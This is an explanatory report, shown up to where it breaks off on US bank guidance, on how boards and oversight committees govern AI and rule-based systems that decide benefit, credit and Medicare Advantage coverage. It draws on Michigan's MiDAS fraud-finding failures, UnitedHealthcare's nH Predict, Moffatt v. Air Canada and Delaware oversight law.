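# Board and committee oversight of AI in benefit, credit and medical coverage decisions

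## The decisions and the bodies that oversee them

Public agencies, lenders and health insurers use statistical models and AI to help decide who receives a benefit or loan and which medical care an insurance plan covers. The model takes facts about a case and returns a score or a recommendation. The organisation supplies eligibility rules, a threshold (the score at which a case passes, fails or goes to a person), reviewers, a letter with the result, and some way to contest it. The model and these other parts make up the decision system, which produces the decision a person receives.

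Several groups answer for that system. The board is at the top, and its directors answer for the whole organisation. In a public agency, the most senior leaders fill this role. Boards do much of their work through board committees, which are groups of directors that follow a subject such as risk or audit for the full board. An oversight committee is made up of managers and specialists rather than directors. It approves, limits, reviews or stops decision systems and reports to the board.

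### Three requests

Suppose a warehouse worker loses her job and claims unemployment benefit from a US state. Practice differs between states, but a typical system uses her application form, the wage reports that employers file with the state, and her last employer's account of why she left. Fixed rules determine whether she earned enough to qualify and how much she would receive. A model then scores the claim for the risk of fraud or error, which doesn't affect whether she qualifies. If the score is below a threshold, the agency pays if the rules allow it. If the score is above the threshold, payment can be delayed for weeks while a caseworker checks her identity, asks for documents or calls the employer. The agency then sends her a notice with the outcome, the reason and the deadline for an appeal, which goes to a hearing officer who can take new evidence.

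A loan application usually moves faster. The lender combines what the applicant states about income and debts with a credit bureau report, and a model estimates the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Many lenders set two thresholds. For example, a lender might immediately approve applicants whose estimated risk is under 3%, immediately refuse those above 8%, and have an underwriter review the rest. US credit law treats a refusal as an adverse action, so the lender must give its reasons. Applicants have few ways to appeal. They can ask the lender to reconsider or dispute a mistake with the credit bureau, but no tribunal hears appeals from people whose only complaint is that they were refused a loan.

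The third request comes from a hospital, where doctors want to move a patient recovering from a stroke to a skilled nursing facility for short-term nursing and rehabilitation. She has Medicare Advantage, the form of Medicare coverage that private insurers run, and will probably need prior authorization, the insurer's decision before treatment on whether it will cover it. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) that 95% of Medicare Advantage enrollees are in plans that require prior authorization for such stays.

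The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report, describes how Medicare Advantage insurers decided whether to cover care after a hospital stay, drawing on more than 280,000 pages from the three largest. At UnitedHealthcare, the hospital submitted the patient's details online or by phone to naviHealth, a sister company that managed this care. An algorithm called nH Predict then projected the patient's needs from the records of similar patients. For one patient who entered a facility in June 2019, it projected 16.6 days of care, and the patient's lawyer said naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17.

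Whether nH Predict also influenced admissions is disputed. A company presentation from January 2022 described a care coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient was still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm made no admission decisions and that the presentation was wrong if it suggested otherwise.

A different UnitedHealthcare model, which a company committee considered in 2021, shows how a threshold can work in this field. It split requested procedures into those the software "auto approved" and those it "force pended", or set aside for review by clinical and non-clinical staff. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations lists three factors the model weighed, which were the service's current denial rate, its potential for fraud and waste, and the money saved by automating an approval instead of paying a reviewer.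 These factors describe the service and the insurer's costs, not the patient. All three insurers told the subcommittee that only a physician can issue a final denial on grounds of "medical necessity", their term for whether the care suits the patient's condition under the coverage criteria.

The insurer must tell the patient about a denial and her right to appeal. An appeal can go through five levels. The patient first asks the insurer to reconsider. If it refuses or misses its deadline, the case passes automatically to an independent reviewer with its own doctors, under contract to the federal Medicare agency. The next three levels are a Medicare hearings office, the Medicare Appeals Council and a federal judge. Few patients appeal, but most who do succeed at the first level.

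### Four uses of a model

The same kind of score can do quite different jobs, and a good deal of the argument about AI in these decisions turns on which job it has:

- The software approves a request that meets its conditions, and nobody looks at the file.
- The software sorts cases for review, without proposing an answer.
- The software recommends a denial, and a person decides.
- The software denies, and no person sees the case before the notice goes out.

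The unemployment agency uses its risk score to sort claims. The lender's model approves applications at one end of its scoring range and denies them at the other. Health insurers mostly describe their systems as approving and sorting coverage requests.

The best data on health insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state insurance regulators. For its *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, sixteen states questioned 93 health insurers, with answers due in January 2025. Of the 76 that sold individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 had it in production. Nine were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for denial, and four had it in production. The survey's summary counts all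 nine, or 12%, as companies that "use" AI for denials, which overstates current use. The denial question also doesn't distinguish software that recommends a denial from software that decides on one.

NAIC also asked in its survey what share of each company's algorithms ran with no human intervention. Of the 84 companies that answered, 54 reported zero and two reported 75%, while 57 reported having at least some models that suggest an answer to a person. These figures cover everything an insurer does, including marketing and fraud detection, so they don't establish how coverage denials are made. The companies reported the figures themselves, but they had one less reason to distort them because the states had agreed not to use the answers to judge compliance.

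In practice, the line between sorting and recommending is blurry. CVS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that its software could not issue a final denial. Its reviewers could still see the software's recommendations, though CVS said it did not direct them to look. At UnitedHealthcare, reviews were faster and the denial rate was higher in early tests of the model that approved requests or held them for review, though clinicians still made every denial. According to the committee's minutes, the rate rose because of contrary evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, but a flag on a file could also have made reviewers more willing to deny requests, and the higher denial rate alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

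### The scale of use

Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization determinations in 2024, about 1.7 per enrollee, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). They denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in full or in part. A change of one percentage point in the denial rate would affect about half a million requests a year. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, completed only about 628,000 such reviews that year because it requires them for few services. That may change, because in January 2026 the government began a trial in six states that uses AI and similar tools to review additional services.

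Denial rates vary widely around the average, both by insurer and by type of care. UnitedHealth Group denied 12.8% of requests, while Elevance Health denied 4.2%. According to KFF's summary, federal inspectors found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities, 54% for inpatient rehabilitation and 65% for long-term care hospitals. These figures cover all determinations, whether or not software was involved.

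Among the 93 insurers in the NAIC survey, 84% used AI somewhere in their business. The survey left out Medicare Advantage, so its percentages should not be applied to the 53 million. Prior authorization was one of the areas where AI use was less developed. NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that 29% of companies had AI in production there, compared with 70% in the wider management of how members use care, but those shares exclude companies with no plans in the area. The 29% represents 18 companies, which seems inconsistent with the 29 companies that reported AI in production for approvals in the individual market alone. The true level is therefore uncertain even for early 2025, and it has probably risen since.

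The evidence on lenders is thinner. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate UK finance, published their latest AI survey in October 2026. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed between the surveys. Firms remain wary of letting AI make the decision itself. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 2% had deployed AI agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact decisions, such as approving customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments.

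These surveys cover insurers and asset managers as well as banks. Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* gives the only figure about credit itself, from the 2024 round: 16% of firms used AI for credit risk assessment and another 19% planned to. The other firms may still use statistical models to lend, as lenders have for decades. Surveys of "AI" can miss these older methods. The NAIC's definition, for instance, excludes fixed scorecards, which can refuse a person just as wrongly as a neural network can.

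### Two kinds of error

A wrongful denial is the refusal of a benefit, loan or treatment to someone who met the criteria that applied. A wrongful approval is the approval of a case that did not meet them. These definitions need some care in lending, because the lender writes most of the criteria. It is a wrongful denial if a lender turns away a qualified applicant because the credit bureau mixed up two people's records. A loan to a borrower who met every criterion is not a wrongful approval, even if the borrower then falls ill and stops paying and the lender loses money.

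Different parties bear the costs of wrongful denials and wrongful approvals. A patient whose insurer wrongly denies a nursing facility stay must pay for it herself, appeal or go without. Medicare's average payment for such a stay was about $16,000 in 2023. Even when patients eventually received post-acute care, the inspectors found that an initial denial delayed it by five to six days on average, and KFF points out that many patients owe a daily charge for the hospital bed while they wait. The insurer, which receives a fixed payment per member, bears the cost of a wrongful approval. A lender likewise bears most of the loss on a bad loan, though the borrower is left with a debt and a damaged credit record. Taxpayers initially pay for public benefits approved in error, but agencies often reclaim overpayments, and the claimant then owes money she may have already spent on rent.

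Organisations therefore detect wrongful approvals more easily than wrongful denials. Wrongful approvals appear in their accounts as losses and overpayments. A wrongful denial produces a saving, and the organisation learns of the error only if the person complains or someone reviews the refused files. When CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals", for example, it counted "Mistake" approvals, meaning requests that the model approved but CVS thought it should deny. These were ten times as common for post-acute care as for acute hospital admissions. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations interpreted this as a concern about profit. Whatever the motive, CVS defined a mistake by its own view of what it should deny, which may or may not match Medicare's criteria.

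### Who oversees what

Suppose the managers who run an insurer's prior authorization want to lower the score at which software can approve a request on its own from 90 to 80. They write the proposal and are responsible for the results if it goes ahead. Risk staff who do not report to those managers then challenge it. They might take a sample of past requests that scored between 80 and 90 and have clinicians decide them afresh. This is part of validation, in which people who did not build the model test whether it is sound and accurate enough for its stated use. The oversight committee considers the proposal and the challenge, and can approve the change, refuse it, or approve it with limits, such as for six months and outpatient care only. Later, internal audit checks whether the managers kept to those terms and whether the risk staff did their testing. Audit reports to a board committee so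 that the people it examines cannot suppress its findings.

The board has set the limits within which everyone else works, though it never discusses the number 80. Under these limits, for instance, no denial goes out without a clinician's decision, and managers must stop and explain if the rate of wrongful denials exceeds what the board will tolerate. The board receives reports on whether the limits are being met, questions management about them, and can replace managers who ignore them.

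Organisations use other names for these bodies and divide the roles less neatly. One insurer told NAIC that a "program owner" answers for each AI project and that internal audit reviews the programs. Another has an "AI/Machine Learning Review Board", which decides how much human involvement each model needs. Its members include product developers, so it is an oversight committee in the sense used here, not a board of directors. UnitedHealthcare's equivalent, the Utilization Management Program Committee, decides which services need prior authorization. In 2021 it tentatively approved a model that either approved requests or held them for review, and agreed to revisit whether some rules should send more cases to people. When members asked whether another tool, which pointed reviewers to evidence in the file, might introduce bias, they were told that the reviewing doctor or nurse had to verify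 the evidence, which left individual reviewers to deal with any bias case by case.

In Britain the FCA expects named senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the regulator praised one firm for setting up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment, and found that others had added governance only after deployment. NAIC reports that nearly 92% of the health insurers it surveyed have AI principles modelled on its own. However, principles are easy to adopt, and having them is little evidence that anyone with the power to refuse a system has ever done so.

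A board's role in model validation is to ask who validated the model, whether those people were independent of its builders, what they found and what managers changed as a result. It leaves the testing to others because directors meet only a handful of times a year, few could run the tests, and if they did, nobody would be left to oversee the testing. The answers are useful only if the validation is reliable, and it may not be. At the meetings with banks and insurers covered in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants described a shortage of AI skills in risk teams, and several thought that the traditional method, tracing how a model's inputs lead to its outputs, no longer worked for the most complex systems. A board that hears this from its own risk staff can pay for more of them or keep the model out of use until they can validate it.

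## Why a model's error is the organisation's error

Four claims support holding an organisation responsible, rather than its software or supplier, when a model wrongly refuses someone a benefit. The model repeats its mistake in every similar case. The organisation chose the target, data, threshold and staffing that led to the mistake. It gains from some errors while other people bear the harm. The law generally treats the organisation as the decision-maker, whatever tool it used. These claims are not equally strong. Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud using a system called MiDAS, which is a good test of all four.

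### How repeated errors add up

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 cases and has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong. It should expect 500 errors. How far the real number strays from 500 depends on whether the errors are connected, and the variance of the number of errors measures this:

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

N is the number of cases, p is the error rate and r is the correlation between errors in any two cases. If r is 0, a mistake in one case doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. If r is 1, the agency gets every case right or every case wrong. The formula adds the variances of the N cases, p(1 − p) each, to the covariances of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of cases, rp(1 − p) each. With 10,000 cases there are almost 100 million such pairs, so even a small correlation greatly increases the total variance.

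If the errors are independent, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 22, and nearly every batch of 10,000 cases will contain between 435 and 565 errors. If r is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 690. The number of errors can't fall below zero, so the distribution must be lopsided, with fewer than 500 errors in most batches and thousands in a few.

A hidden fault can produce a correlation of about this size. Suppose a wage-data feed has a one-in-six chance of being broken, and the agency gets 2% of cases wrong when the feed works and 20% wrong when it doesn't. The average error rate is still 5%, but the agency makes either about 200 errors or about 2,000. Deciding more cases doesn't help, because they all depend on the same feed. With r at 0.1, the error rate has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, however large the batch.

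The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. Correlation doesn't raise the expected number of errors, and it can make them easier to correct, because fixing the feed stops them all at once. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and each claimant sees only her own letter. Only the agency can see that it has sent the same letter to thousands of people. Ignorance is therefore a poor excuse once the complaints start to look alike, although repetition alone doesn't prove that the organisation was careless.

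### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system worked by fixed rules, and the parts that decided fraud used no machine learning. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained how those rules worked in a ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, one of the lawsuits that followed.

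MiDAS compared each person's benefit claims with the wages that employers report every quarter. The agency asked employers to break these wages down by week. If an employer didn't, MiDAS spread the total evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost his job, and properly claimed benefits for the other seven. MiDAS would assign him $500 of earnings in every week, and he would appear to have hidden $3,500 while on benefits. (Australia's Robodebt scheme, which comes up later under stopping a system, also relied on averaged income.)

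A mismatch triggered a questionnaire on whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and then on why she believed she was entitled to benefits, with a list of possible answers. If she chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or certified the claim for her, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud, even if she had just denied any intent. It also did so if she did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Michigan law required an intentional misrepresentation, but MiDAS could not judge intent.

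Many people never replied because they never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched back through six years of claims, so it often sent questions to people who had stopped receiving benefits long before and had no reason to check their online accounts. The emails telling them to log in didn't mention fraud. When the post office returned a letter as undeliverable, the agency kept writing to the same address. The US Department of Labor, which monitors state unemployment programmes, later found that most of the automated findings of intentional misrepresentation it reviewed resulted from an unreturned questionnaire.

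A finding of fraud had heavier consequences than a wrongful denial, because the claimant had to return benefits she had already received and pay a penalty. The penalty was usually twice the overpayment if the overpayment was less than $500 and four times otherwise, with interest at 1% a month. If she didn't appeal within 30 days and didn't pay, the agency could seize her tax refunds and take money from her wages. MiDAS issued the notices and payment demands automatically.

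Patti Jo Cahoo, who gave the federal case its name, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. Her case wasn't fully automated, because an examiner had opened the fraud investigation by hand. Her claim that she didn't know about it is also open to doubt, because someone checked her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding of fraud a year later. Grant Bauserman's case is clearer. The Michigan Supreme Court recounted in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that the agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned his money.

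### How many people, and how many errors

The agency stopped using the software to decide fraud cases in August 2015, four months after claimants first sued. The 93% error rate that press reports usually cite comes from a partial review in 2016, in which the state re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

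The completed review gave a lower figure for a larger group. The agency's parent department published the results in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Between October 2013 and August 2015 the agency had alleged fraud against 49,910 people, some of them more than once. Reviewers looked again at 62,784 cases in which the person had received a penalty and hadn't appealed:

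| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

That is about 44,000 reversals. The division between the two groups is less certain than it looks in the table. In the federal litigation, the agency estimated that auto-adjudication might have produced only 14.8% of its fraud findings, but based on the table, the share is 64% of the findings reviewed. The two figures probably use different definitions, because a single case could be handled by software at some stages and by staff at others.

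A reversal also didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended fraud. The agency had an interest in saying so, though its explanation fits a system that couldn't judge intent. Some of the reversed cases may have involved real fraud that the agency could no longer prove. The original findings still didn't meet the legal test for fraud, which required evidence of intent.

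Some of the people accused faced criminal charges as well as losing money. The state dropped the charges against 186 of them, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). By early 2019 it had also refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people whose fraud findings it had reversed, but about 500 others had still not claimed their refunds, and the Michigan Governor's Office asked the public to help find them in *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). The agency had repeatedly written to these people at out-of-date addresses.

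### Who chose the rules

The system mostly worked as designed. Somebody decided to average wages, to look back six years, and to treat a claimant's silence as guilt and "I needed the money" as a confession. These choices played the same role as the choice of target, data and threshold in a statistical model. The staffing was also a choice. One of the contractors, CSG Government Solutions, recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". The caseworkers had thought such findings too harsh on claimants. Their reluctance was the last check on weak accusations, and the automation was meant to remove it.

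The wage-averaging error was also predictable before launch. Averaging makes anyone who works for part of a quarter and claims benefits for the rest appear to have worked throughout, and most people who lose a job do so partway through a quarter. Working through a few made-up cases on paper would have revealed the problem.

Other errors are harder to trace to a decision. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that state records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a major fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without the information it needed. Employers who didn't supply weekly wages also contributed, and state law, not the agency, set the size of the penalties. Although nobody at the agency chose the import fault, the agency did choose to issue findings of fraud without having a person check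 whether the file was complete, which allowed the fault to harm people.

Some critics go further and see a deliberate attempt to reduce payments. Steve Gray, who had exposed the false accusations as an advocate for claimants and later ran the agency, told Bridge Michigan that the low share of jobless people receiving benefits was "baked into the system". The share who qualified had fallen from 40% to 27% by 2019. But Michigan had also tightened its eligibility laws two years before it introduced MiDAS, so the fall can't be attributed to the software alone.

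### Who gained

Penalties and interest from fraud findings go into a state fund. According to a fiscal brief from the Michigan House of Representatives, the fund's yearly revenue rose from $13.1 million in fiscal year 2010 to $61.0 million in 2016, and more than half of the increase came after MiDAS started. The year-end balance grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $160.1 million in 2018. In December 2016, the week the 93% figure became public, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that legislators had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget.

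These figures show that the state benefited, but not that it wanted false accusations. Employers who pay their contributions late also pay into the fund, and revenue was already rising before MiDAS. The same software later contributed to mistakes in the opposite direction. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the agency closed most of 2.1 million fraud investigations during the pandemic, partly because of rules in MiDAS. It also reported that investigators had not tried to recover the money or charge penalties in 96.7% of the fraudulent claims that auditors sampled. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that a separate audit found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes.

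The strength of the incentive also varies by field. A health insurer keeps the money when it wrongly denies a claim. A lender that refuses a reliable borrower loses the interest it would have earned, so it has a commercial reason to find some of its wrongful denials, though it can't readily see them. The argument from financial gain shouldn't rest on bad motives, because an honest manager can still be slow to investigate an error that makes her budget look healthy. That is a reason to have someone else investigate, especially where the organisation keeps the whole saving.

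### What courts and lenders' law require

A Canadian tribunal rejected the excuse that the software was to blame. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that stated the opposite, and Air Canada refused the refund.

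In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, held that the airline's chatbot was part of its website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

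People often cite the case for more than it supports. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. Moffatt also had to show negligence, meaning that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to keep its information accurate. Air Canada offered almost no evidence that it had. A company that had tested its chatbot properly and kept the results might have had a defence. So the ruling rejects the idea that software is responsible for its own errors, but it doesn't make an organisation liable for every error its software makes.

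US credit law similarly makes the lender, not the model's developer, responsible for explaining adverse decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that takes adverse action must be able to tell the applicant the specific main reasons. Telling her that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The rules make no exception for models that are hard to interpret. If a lender can't work out why its model refused someone, it can't give an accurate reason and shouldn't be using the model for that decision.

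According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, Circular 2022-03 from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, said the duty still applied to creditors who used complex algorithms, including AI, in any part of a credit decision. Circular 2023-03 dealt with how lenders should use the bureau's sample forms for these notices. The bureau has since withdrawn both. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* list gives 12 May 2025 as the date for the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) includes the 2023 circular in the same batch.

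The withdrawal removed the bureau's explanation of the duty but left the duty in place, since withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal a statute or a regulation. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the bureau's notice that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", and the National Consumer Law Center has explained how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court (NCLC (2025) covers all 67 documents). Lenders now have less official detail to follow and probably less reason to fear enforcement by the bureau. Even strict compliance doesn't fully meet a lender's responsibility, because a lender can truthfully explain a refusal that was based on somebody else's credit record.

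Michigan's lawsuits show how slowly legal responsibility can lead to compensation. The first suit, against state officials, ended in 2017 with an agreement to review the fraud findings. In *Cahoo*, claimants sued three contractors and nineteen members of the agency's staff. The District Court refused to let them sue as a class because MiDAS had affected people in too many different ways. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained, and a federal appeals court had ruled that two agency supervisors had qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they break clearly established law. The opinion, available on FindLaw as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, did not decide whether the notices and questionnaires were constitutional or whether the supervisors had directed their design. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

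The suit against the agency itself went better for the plaintiffs. In *Bauserman*, the Michigan Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that people could claim damages from the state for violations of its constitution. The majority held that the state is responsible for what its agents do, whether or not they were following an official policy. Two of the three dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test, which allows damages in some cases, and thought this case didn't meet it. The court was ruling on whether the claim could proceed, so it assumed, without deciding, that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

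Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million. A court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency had stopped the automated findings, as announced in Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains that the settlement covered people who had paid, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to present their side. An earlier ruling on time limits had reduced the number further, and about 3,200 of the nearly 50,000 people the agency had accused qualified. Their lawyer told Bridge Michigan that they would all recover more than they had lost.

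### Why this might call for a committee

An organisation that is responsible for its model's errors still has to decide who oversees the model. The usual reason for choosing a group over one capable manager is that no single person sees the whole decision system. In Michigan, according to the appeals court's opinion on FindLaw, the agency's technology director led the project and staff worked in teams on different parts of it. One team drafted both the fraud questionnaire and the notices, and contractors helped to build the software. Someone who understood payroll reports could have spotted the flaw in the averaging, a lawyer could have objected to the missing test of intent, and mail room staff knew how many letters came back. An oversight committee brings these people together before the system goes live, and includes some people who don't gain from the system's savings.

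The argument is plausible, but nobody can know whether such a committee would have refused MiDAS. A committee of the managers who wanted more findings of fraud would probably have approved the system, and everyone involved would have felt safer. The US Department of Labor and Michigan's Auditor General, both outside the agency, documented many of the faults.

One objection is that human reviewers make systematic errors too, and Michigan provides plenty of evidence for this. The state reversed 44% of the fraud findings that investigators had handled. Partway through the review of those cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported 6,872 reversals, 72% of them due to wage averaging. That is nearly 5,000 cases with the same mistake, all with some staff involvement. When employees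 made the fraud decision themselves, they used the same logic trees as the software.

Suppose 50 reviewers decide 200 cases each, and each has personal habits that create a correlation of 0.1 among her own errors but none with her colleagues'. The formula then gives a standard deviation of about 100 across all 10,000 cases. That is well above the 22 for independent errors but far below the 690 for a correlation of 0.1 across all cases, because different reviewers' habits partly cancel out. If the reviewers all follow the same faulty manual, the errors it causes no longer cancel out. The shared rule causes the correlation, and it matters much less whether a computer or a caseworker applies it. The objection is therefore correct, and the best response is to widen the committee's work to cover the manual, the training and the reviewers as well as the model, since a process carried out by people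 needs oversight too.

The next objection is that a model can be better than the people it replaces because it is consistent. Two applicants with identical files get the same answer, which an office of caseworkers can't guarantee. Consistency also makes errors easier to correct. MiDAS treated every unanswered questionnaire as fraud, and when the state reviewed those findings, it overturned all of them.

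A committee that always prefers human decisions would do harm. Suppose reviewers get 7% of cases wrong, with independent errors, and a model gets 4% wrong, with a correlation of 0.1 between errors in any two cases. In 10,000 cases, the model makes 300 fewer errors on average. But the standard deviation of its error count is about 620, compared with about 26 for the reviewers, so it will occasionally do far worse than they would. Choosing between them means deciding how much risk of a very bad batch to accept for a better average. The people who run the system shouldn't make that choice alone, because the decisions affect other people. Michigan's own figures don't show whether software or staff did better, because the agency didn't assign cases to them at random and the investigators only saw cases that the software had already flagged.

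The hardest objection to answer is that one accountable executive may do the job better than a group. Each member of a committee can assume that somebody else has read the file, and afterwards nobody is clearly to blame. Michigan's experience partly supports this. Responsibility was already spread across teams, and years of litigation did not establish that any individual was responsible. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had taken over six months after MiDAS went live. According to the Associated Press (2017), her superiors moved her to "special projects" in January 2017. The automated findings had ended 17 months earlier.

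A single executive in charge of a system may have inherited it without approving it, as Moffett-Massey did. She may also be responsible for a budget that benefits from the system's errors, and she is unlikely to understand payroll data, statistics and constitutional law equally well. An organisation can reduce these problems by naming one executive as the system's owner, giving a committee the power to refuse what she proposes, and recording who voted for what. Whether this works better in practice than an executive alone depends on evidence discussed later, and what directors themselves owe is a question of law. The facts from Michigan support independent challenge more strongly than they support a committee as such. The agency needed somebody outside the project who could ask what happened when a claimant didn't reply, and who could keep the system switched off until the answer was something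 better than a finding of fraud.

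## What the law asks of boards and committees

Few laws require a board or committee to oversee the models behind benefit, credit or coverage decisions. Most duties come from broader rules about how companies, banks, insurers and government departments manage themselves. These duties differ in whom they cover and in what happens when they aren't met. MiDAS is a useful test case for them because it ran on fixed rules, while much of the newer law covers only statistical models or AI.

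### Company directors in Delaware

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, and its law governs their directors wherever the company does business. The directors' duty of oversight comes from a case about Caremark, a company that treated patients at home. Caremark had pleaded guilty to fraud over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and it paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. When the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement in 1996, it wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure news of such problems reaches them. It also made liability very hard to prove. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), a law firm's article, quotes the test as "only a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight".

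The Delaware Supreme Court restated the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and described two ways directors can breach it. They can fail to set up any system of reporting and controls, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring its warnings. The court treated these as alternatives, so either is enough, although Akin Gump joins them with "and". The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff didn't report suspicious transactions. The board had a reporting system, but employees had failed to use it properly. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit because a system can fail without bad faith by the directors.

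Bad faith is the test because, under Delaware law, a company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have such a clause. The clause can't excuse disloyalty, which includes knowingly neglecting the job. Shareholders therefore have to show that the directors knew they weren't doing their duty, and judges dismiss most of these suits before hearing any evidence.

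In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries go ahead. Listeria in the company's ice cream had killed three people in 2015. Managers had food safety procedures and government inspectors visited the plants, but the shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule that managers had to report on it. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company with one product and that, on the facts alleged, the directors had made no effort of their own to monitor it.

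By the same reasoning, a health insurer's board should monitor whether its coverage decisions are lawful, since deciding what to pay for is a large part of an insurer's business. A court might not accept the comparison, and even if it did, the duty has limits. Delaware judges have mainly applied it to companies that broke the law and have been reluctant to use it against directors whose business risks turned out badly. A lawful credit model that turns away thousands of reliable borrowers would probably count as a business risk. The claim also belongs to the company, so if it succeeds, the directors or their insurers pay the company rather than the patient who went without a nursing facility.

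In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers owe the same duty of oversight as directors, within their own areas. A chief risk officer who sits on an oversight committee and sees signs of unlawful denials therefore has her own duty to report them upwards.

No Delaware court appears to have applied these cases to a board's oversight of AI. Akin Gump wrote about that question in March 2026 and cited no such decision. The firm thinks it plausible that even well-governed companies lack the board-level reporting on AI that the duty requires, and it suggests adding AI to the charter of a board committee. A law firm has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but this advice takes little effort to follow. A board that receives regular reports on its decision systems and responds to bad news in them has very probably met the duty, even if its response turns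 out to be inadequate. This standard is low and leaves the design of the oversight almost entirely to the company.

### Banks in the United States

US bank regulators used to ask more of directors. Their 2011 guidance on model risk made the board and senior management responsible for establishing a bank's framework for managing its models. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated that guidance as though it had the force of law. Three federal regulators replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as letter SR 26-2, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also adopted it.

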